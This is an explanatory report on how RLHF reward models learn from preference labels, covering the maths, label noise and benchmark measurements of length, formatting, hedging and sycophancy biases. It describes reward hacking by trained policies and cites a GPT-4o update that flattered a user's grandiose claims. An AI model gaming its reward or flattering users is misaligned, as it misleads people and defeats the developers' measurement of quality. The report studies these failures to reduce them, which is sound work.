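# Spurious preferences in reward models and information-theoretic methods for removing them

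## How does a reward model learn from preferences, and what can go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how good people would find the answer. Chatbot developers train their language models on these scores because nobody can write down a formula for what users want. To train the reward model, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit the model's scores to the choices. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

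But people's choices correlate with more than quality. Longer answers, neatly formatted answers and answers that agree with the user tend to win comparisons, and a network trained on these choices can learn to reward those properties even when they don't make an answer better. Researchers have proposed many remedies, some of which draw on information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

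### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes a three-step recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it on questions with good answers until it answers reliably. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

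The second step uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. Comparisons also contain less information. The chosen answer may be wrong and still be better than the rejected one. Labelers in Anthropic's early work graded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred.

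The reward model is usually a copy of the language model from the first step, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single score $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one answer beats another is its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as $e^{r}$, this becomes

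$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 means nothing until there is another answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

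$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the network gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the labeler had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31 nats. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit, whichever answer the labeler picks, and a lead of 3 points for the chosen answer cuts the loss to 0.05. Because the loss never reaches zero, training on a pair that the network already ranks correctly still pushes its two scores apart, though more weakly as the gap grows, and any property of the text that helps widen the gap will lower the loss.

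### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model is ready, developers hold it fixed and adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in it is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the policy favours answers that the reference would almost never have written. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy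 near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. Putting the KL term inside the expectation and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

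$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$, then normalizes by $Z(x)$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two answers, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training pushes the policy toward this optimum but only approximates it, because summing over every possible answer to compute $Z(x)$ is infeasible. The score in the exponent includes any part that comes from length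 or formatting.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this reward is put into the Bradley-Terry loss, the prompt term cancels. The language model can therefore be trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, though its probabilities serve as an implicit reward model fitted to the same labels.

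A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### What the label leaves open

Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice can be frozen. One answer reads "Yes, it can." The other also says yes, but adds that the rice should be cooled quickly, stored in a sealed container, and reheated until steaming hot. A labeler picks the second answer, and most people would agree because the advice is useful. That answer is also several times as long, and the label records only that it won. A reward model that scored answers by usefulness would rank it higher, and so would one that scored them by word count. If the difference between the two answers' scores is the same in both models, their losses on this pair are identical.

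Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that length and usefulness ordinarily go together in preference data, because annotators are instructed to choose the more informative answer and informative answers are usually longer. More pairs of this kind would not show whether annotators prefer length or usefulness. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that reward models can interpret the same human feedback in several ways even when training data is ample. Only pairs in which the longer answer is not the more useful one could distinguish the two preferences.

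Length is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the data without itself making an answer better. The extra words in the rice answer helped because of their content, and the same amount of padding would not have helped. A learned bias is a trained reward model's reliance on a spurious feature. Some reward models trained on a dataset with spurious features may not learn the corresponding biases, and others may learn them to different degrees.

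Formatting and sycophancy can play the same role as length. Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of truth. Lambert regards it as the more stubborn problem. Developers can detect wordiness and formatting habits fairly easily, whereas the labelers themselves like agreement, often in ways the labeling instructions don't cover. Current reward models show all of these biases to varying degrees, and noise in the labels makes them harder to separate from real preferences.

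Training a policy against a flawed reward can lead to reward hacking, often called reward over-optimisation, in which the policy's score rises through flaws in the reward while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that help no more than plain ones, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o produced extreme sycophancy; when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called it "incredibly powerful".

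True quality is hard to observe, so researchers often study the effect in simulation. Miao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a smaller reward model on preference pairs labeled by the gold model, then trained a policy on the smaller model's scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores began to fall. This set-up lets researchers see the divergence, although the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

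In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, which Lambert recounts, researchers split a dataset of real preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. This kind of test catches errors specific to one reward model. It would probably miss a preference for longer responses that both halves of the data share, because both models would learn it and both scores would rise together.

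### Two meanings of "inductive bias"

Papers on reward models use the phrase "inductive bias" for two different things. In machine learning generally, it means a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others. The standard definition, from a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. A learner needs this kind of bias because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, and without a preference among them it could never predict a new case.

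A reward model gets part of that leaning from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

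Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then held steady. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and at that size reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both. One-word replies are a narrow test, but because the data and settings were the same, the difference between the reward models must come from the models they started from.

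Li and colleagues use "inductive bias" to mean length, formatting and sycophancy in preference data. These are spurious features, which are properties of the examples and not of the learner. From here on, this report uses "inductive bias" in Mitchell's sense, except when describing a paper that uses Li and colleagues' sense.

Spurious features and inductive bias interact. In the rice example, the spurious feature in the data makes "reward length" a workable rule, and the learner's inductive bias helps determine whether the network adopts that rule, "reward useful advice", or some mixture of the two.

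### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the remedies measure a reward model's dependence on a spurious feature in bits, which takes two definitions. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

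Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If the reports are always true, hearing one removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If the friend answers at random, it is zero. If the reports are right nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is that of the lopsided coin, 0.47 bits, so the report carries 0.53 bits. A friend who always lies is as informative as one who never does, because the listener can simply reverse the report.

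Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it is a stricter test of independence than correlation. Suppose answers come in three lengths, short, medium and long, each equally common, and a reader approves of only the medium ones. The correlation between length and approval is zero, because approval rises and then falls by the same amount as length increases. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, because length determines approval completely. Li and colleagues use this argument against earlier methods that penalise only the linear correlation between a reward model's scores and a feature.

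The coin example also applies to preference pairs. The hidden toss is which of two answers the labeler chose, and the report is which answer is longer. The label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so no feature of the answers can share more than 1 bit of information with it. If the longer answer wins three comparisons in four, and the winner is equally likely to be shown first or second, length carries 0.19 bits of information about the label. Some of that may come from useful detail in the longer answers and some from a preference for length itself, but the 0.19-bit total does not separate the two.

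## How much do preference labels say about quality?

An annotator may read several hundred words to produce one preference label, which carries at most one bit of information. The label does not record why the annotator made the choice or how close it was. Mistakes and disagreements reduce the information further, sometimes to a small fraction of a bit.

### From error rates to bits

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that the better answer is equally likely to come first or second. Annotators pick the worse answer with probability $e$, which is the same for every pair. The label then works like the friend's report of a coin toss, with the position of the better answer as the hidden toss. In bits, the information it carries about which answer is better is

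$$1 - H(e), \qquad \text{where } H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, $H(0.25) = 0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415 \approx 0.81$, and each label carries 0.19 bits. If 39% are wrong, $H$ is 0.965 and each label carries 0.035 bits. When the error rate $e$ is near one half, $1-H(e)$ is close to $2.9\,(0.5-e)^2$, so halving the annotators' advantage over guessing cuts the information to about a quarter of its value.

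Under the same assumptions, two annotators agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, the chance that both are right or both are wrong. A developer can also use these assumptions to calculate how many independent labels a pair needs for the majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

| Error rate | Bits per label | Chance that two annotators agree | Labels per pair for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
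| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 82% | 3 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 63% | 9 |
| 39% | 0.035 | 52% | about 55 |

Developers seldom buy nine labels for one pair. They rely on the reward model to pool weak evidence across many pairs, which works only if the errors cancel. In the earlier example, where the longer answer won three comparisons in four, length also carried 0.19 bits of information about the label. In a dataset with both properties, the labels would be as informative about length as about quality.

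The calculation is a simplification, because real pairs differ in difficulty and some have no better answer. The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't treat every choice of the lower-scoring answer as a mistake. When two scores differ by 1, it predicts that the lower-scoring answer will be chosen 27% of the time. The size of the gap can be estimated from that frequency, but not from a single label. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about standard training, which gets the order of two answers from each label and has to infer the strength of the preference by generalising across comparisons. It proposes using side information, such as how long an annotator took to decide, and comparing those times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own choices.

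A nearly even split of labels also doesn't show whether two answers are close in quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the chance of choosing the first answer as $\sigma(t + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality on reflection, $\beta$ is how strongly that difference affects the choice, and $t$ is a constant pull toward one side (the letter $t$ replaces the original symbol). If $t = 0$, a quality difference of 0.1 with $\beta = 2$ gives a 55% chance, and so does a difference of 2 with $\beta = 0.1$. The answers are nearly equal in the first case, while in the second they are far apart but the annotators barely respond to the difference, perhaps because they skimmed or couldn't check the facts. More labels would make the 55% estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

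### How noisy are real labels?

Nobody has a list of true preferences to check labels against, so researchers estimate noise indirectly, for example by having several people judge the same pairs. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three PhD students to judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with ties allowed. Any two of them agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. Earlier work, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, commonly reported 60% to 75% agreement. If all of that earlier disagreement came from people making independent errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 15% to 28%, and a label would carry 0.40 bits of information about the true preference at the lower error rate and 0.15 bits at the higher.

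Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two annotators who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly, but their labels are no use for judging quality. When six language models annotated the same 300 pairs, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 15 pairings, while their agreement with the human annotators ranged from 74% to 90%. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that model annotations are reliable, but it may also mean that models with similar training have similar biases.

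*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 20% to 40% as the usual share of noisy preference pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that compares each recorded label with a classifier's prediction and flags likely mistakes. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

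A flag means that the classifier and the annotator disagreed. The annotator may have been careless or had an unusual but sincere taste, the two answers may have been nearly equal, or the classifier may have been poor. Cleanlab cannot distinguish these cases. Each sample is also a single answer, whereas the annotators compared two. A rejected answer to an easy question can be better than a chosen answer to a hard one, so the labels "chosen" and "rejected" are less meaningful once the pairs are split up.

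The results for other datasets fit this explanation. The same method flagged 3.58% of samples in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF. For these three datasets, Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual answers. The method flagged 47.77% of samples in SHP, which consists of comparisons, as HH-RLHF does.

Agreement rates support the same conclusion. If 39% of HH-RLHF labels were independent random errors, two annotators would agree on only 52% of pairs, well below the range reported in earlier work. The Cleanlab estimate would imply 0.035 bits per label if every flag marked a random error. The agreement rates suggest several times as much if annotators' errors are mostly independent.

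### Random error, shared habits and disagreement

An error rate doesn't show what a reward model will learn from the errors. If the two answers in each of 10,000 pairs are equally good but one is longer, what the model learns about length depends on how the annotators choose between them.

If annotators guess on 10,000 pairs, the longer answer wins about 5,000 times, give or take 50, so one dataset might slightly favour long answers and another short ones. With a hundred times as many pairs, the typical deviation from an even split shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, and the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores approaches zero.

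Random errors also do limited harm where there is a real difference in quality. In Wang and colleagues' model, if people truly prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped, the label favours that answer with probability $(1-e)p + e(1-p)$. For $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.25$, this is 0.7. The score gap that fits the data falls from 2.2 to 0.85, but the better answer still scores higher, as it does whenever $e$ is below one half. A large network can still memorise individual mistakes, which is Pan and colleagues' main worry. These learned quirks vary from one dataset to another because each sample of labels contains different mistakes.

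Now suppose annotators share a habit of favouring length and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. Collecting more pairs makes this estimate more certain but doesn't shrink the gap, so a reward model that can detect length will learn a stable bias towards longer answers.

Annotators can also disagree about what makes an answer better. Suppose half want detail, half want brevity, and each is perfectly consistent. The pooled labels split evenly and the fitted gap is zero, just as it was for the guessers, although every annotator has a strong preference. If 60% wanted detail, the gap would be 0.41, the same as for the shared habit. The reward model would then favor detail for everyone. This would be worse for the minority who want brevity, but the preference would not be spurious, because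 detail does make the answer better for the majority.

Careless labelling produces random error only when the mistakes don't favour a particular kind of answer. If an annotator is too tired to read and picks whichever answer looks more substantial, the mistakes all favour longer answers, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of annotator disagreement into ten categories and found that most cases came from factors such as underspecified tasks or the style of the response. According to *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), that work found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. A single "noise rate" is therefore a poor summary of preference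 data. Disagreement over style is especially hard to classify, since a liking for bullet points may be a sincere taste or a reaction to how organised an answer looks.

### Did the annotators have a preference at all?

All of this assumes that annotators know what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that they often don't. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no stable opinion. Later work showed that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, more people support a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10%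 mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two preference datasets with numerical scores. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers paired similar prompts scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

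The PRISM figure probably overstates how often people contradict themselves about identical text. The analysis matched on prompts, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers to the same prompt. It also gives a pooled count of 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), but only 65 of those 136 had both the same prompt and the same answer, and in 44 of the 65 the answer also came from the same model. In a robustness check on a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, the inconsistency rate was 55%.

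In one of those 44 cases, a person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a view on the spot. For example, a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. These categories rest on the researchers' judgment. Because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common the problem is.

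PluriHarms includes a small sample of three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Most annotators' harm ratings were fairly steady within a pair, with 70.8% staying within 15 points, but 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings could partly be a ceiling effect, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. The inconsistency measure partly allows for this by judging each person's variation against their own usual spread. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether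 removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

When people have no preference between two answers, their labels could still teach a reward model a bias. In the formula from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, having no preference corresponds to $\beta$ near zero, so the choice depends almost entirely on the pull $t$. If that pull comes from an answer's length or polish, averaging many labels gives a very accurate measurement of the pull. Direct comparisons may be less affected than these scores were. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they expect problems mainly with ambiguous or value-laden questions.

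Xu and colleagues separate label variation caused by mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, from legitimate differences in how people weigh accuracy, brevity or empathy. They think these differences are worth preserving for their own sake, and object that the major public datasets use either one annotator per item or a single aggregated label. They ask dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels, as the updated HelpSteer2 does.

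In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) turn that idea into a training target. They train several reward models together so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score the first higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer, models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. They also explain why individual preferences can't be recovered from pooled labels. A 60–40 split could come from two groups with fixed tastes or from one population in which everybody wavers, and infinitely many other mixtures would fit.

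These positions conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues mostly describe differences between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues describe one person giving different answers to the same question. Asking the same annotators the same questions again would help distinguish these two kinds of variation, but few preference datasets include repeated items.

### Training on noisy labels

Several methods try to learn from noisy labels without copying the errors. Wang and colleagues change the loss. If $d$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, they use

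$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(d) + a}{\exp(d) + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, which grows without limit as the model ranks a pair more strongly against its label. With an assumed error rate of 25%, $a$ is one third and the loss never exceeds 1.10 nats. A pair that the model ranks strongly against its label then has almost no effect on training.

SelectiveRM, proposed by Pan and colleagues, matches labelled answers with the reward model's predictions. It uses optimal transport, a technique that pairs two collections of points so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. A pair counts as far apart if the texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. The method leaves a set fraction of the data unmatched and excludes those examples from the update. To test it, the researchers flipped 20% of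 the labels in the three datasets with few flags and left the test labels unchanged. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model explained 77% of the variance in the test labels, compared with 64% under ordinary training.

Both methods look for labels that clash with a pattern in the rest of the data, and a habit shared by annotators is one such pattern. If most annotators favour long answers, similar long answers will carry similar labels and match easily. The label that stands out may come from the one annotator who read carefully and chose the shorter, better answer. A method that discards outliers could then strengthen the bias. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes clean labels are more consistent with the meaning of the text than noisy ones, and that it may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern.

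*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an overlapping team, uses a small set of clean labels to estimate a separate error rate for each example. Noisy labels alone generally don't determine the error rate. If an answer wins 70% of the time, everyone might prefer it with 30% of labels wrong, or 90% might prefer it with 25% wrong. CleanRM then adjusts the loss so that, if those estimates are right, its average equals the loss on clean labels. With 5% of the training data kept clean, the explained variance on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

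In that experiment, "clean" meant that the researchers had not corrupted the original labels. In practice, they suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. An expert who knows to ignore length could supply evidence missing from the original labels. Repeated annotation by the same kind of people would cancel their random errors but keep their preference for long answers, and CleanRM would then correct the reward model toward that preference.

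## Which surface features do current reward models reward?

Developers try to filter the most common annotator habits out of their data, so researchers have to test the finished reward model itself to find out what it rewards. The results depend partly on which test they use.

### Measuring a bias

The simplest test for a length preference is to score many answers and check whether longer ones score higher. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for five reward models on RewardBench 2, a general test set of prompts with good and bad answers. Spearman's correlation between length and score, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 across the five models.

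These figures are hard to interpret. Longer answers are often better, so even a perfect judge of quality might show a positive correlation. Pooling answers to different prompts also compares scores that training never made comparable. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.32 when they pooled all the answers and 0.10 when they compared only answers to the same prompt. The smaller figure matters more in practice because best-of-N sampling and policy training both depend on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

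Researchers can hold quality roughly fixed by building pairs of answers that differ in one feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built 200 pairs for each of several patterns, including bold text, lists and emojis, by taking answers that contained the pattern and making a second version without it. A model that ignored the pattern would favour each version about half the time.

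FsfairX, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, favoured the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 68.5%, but the version with emojis in only 15%. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, favoured bold text in 98% of pairs and was close to even on lists (50.5%) and emojis (55%). "Formatting bias" clearly covers several preferences, and a model can favour one kind of formatting while disfavouring another. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

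A win rate measures how often a feature raises the reward, not by how much. If bold text added 0.01 points on every pair, its win rate would be 100%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of the bold version under the optimal policy would rise by only 11%. An even split may also be the wrong target for some pairs, because bold text can help a reader find the main point.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by varying style and correctness separately. The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors into a copy, and human annotators checked both. GPT-4o then rewrote both answers so that each existed in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every correct version with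 every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three splits.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on the Easy split and badly on the Hard split. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong explanation raised its score to 4.66.

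Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong 2024 reward model, scored 46.6% on the Hard split, where guessing would score 50%. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same kind of data, a public Skywork preference dataset. Over five training runs, it averaged 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, again below chance.

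A rough model of style and correctness sets the chance of ranking a pair correctly to $\sigma(c+s)$ on Easy, $\sigma(c)$ on Normal and $\sigma(c-s)$ on Hard, where $c$ is the effect of correctness and $s$ the effect of style. The Normal score gives $c = 0.88$. The Easy score then gives $s = 1.08$ and the Hard score gives $s = 1.18$. In this model, the effect of style is about 30% larger than that of correctness.

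The difference in length between the styles varies by subject, though. In the chat questions, the correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise style and 423 in the formatted one, about a tenfold difference. In the code questions, they average 503 and 664, a difference of about a third. The detailed wrong answers in chat are also about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, so even the Normal split doesn't match length exactly.

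### Newer models can penalise length

Some developers have made their reward models much less sensitive to style. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, the Skywork-Reward-V2 series has the most robust results on RM-Bench. Its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested belong to this series. The other two are a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, which is built on DeBERTa, a smaller and older network.

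For the length test, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words, respectively. They then had the same model lengthen the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. The first two columns of numbers below show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

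| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Follows the user's wrong answer | Score–length correlation on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 0.61 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 0.37 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 0.47 |
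| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 0.30 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It picked the correct solution far more often when it was longer, so its 83.7% score mostly reflects a preference for length. All four newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was longer. The Ai2 model's accuracy fell 25 points, to near chance.

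Fein and colleagues call this over-correction and attribute it to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. They didn't train matching models with and without the curation, so this cause is an inference. The Llama model may also have made some steps less clear while padding the solutions, which would justify a lower score. But their standard is lenient, since it allows a reward model to score the padded solution below the concise one as long as the padded solution still scores above a wrong one.

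The four newer models have positive length correlations on RewardBench 2 but penalise verbosity in the mathematics test. These results are compatible because a longer answer to an open question may cover more, while padding adds nothing to a complete solution. The effect also depends on how extreme the lengths are. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 ordinary attempts at each GSM8K problem, the correlation between score and length within a problem was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models, compared with 0.30 for the DeBERTa model. The penalty appeared when they stretched a solution to nearly three times its usual length. On AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlation was slightly negative for the Ai2 model and slightly positive for the three Skywork models.

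### Hedging, agreement and position

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat expressions of doubt by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers from four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

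None of the five models reliably followed this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one only 0.7% of the time. A policy trained on those scores would be rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it was right. One exception was the Ai2 model, which favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

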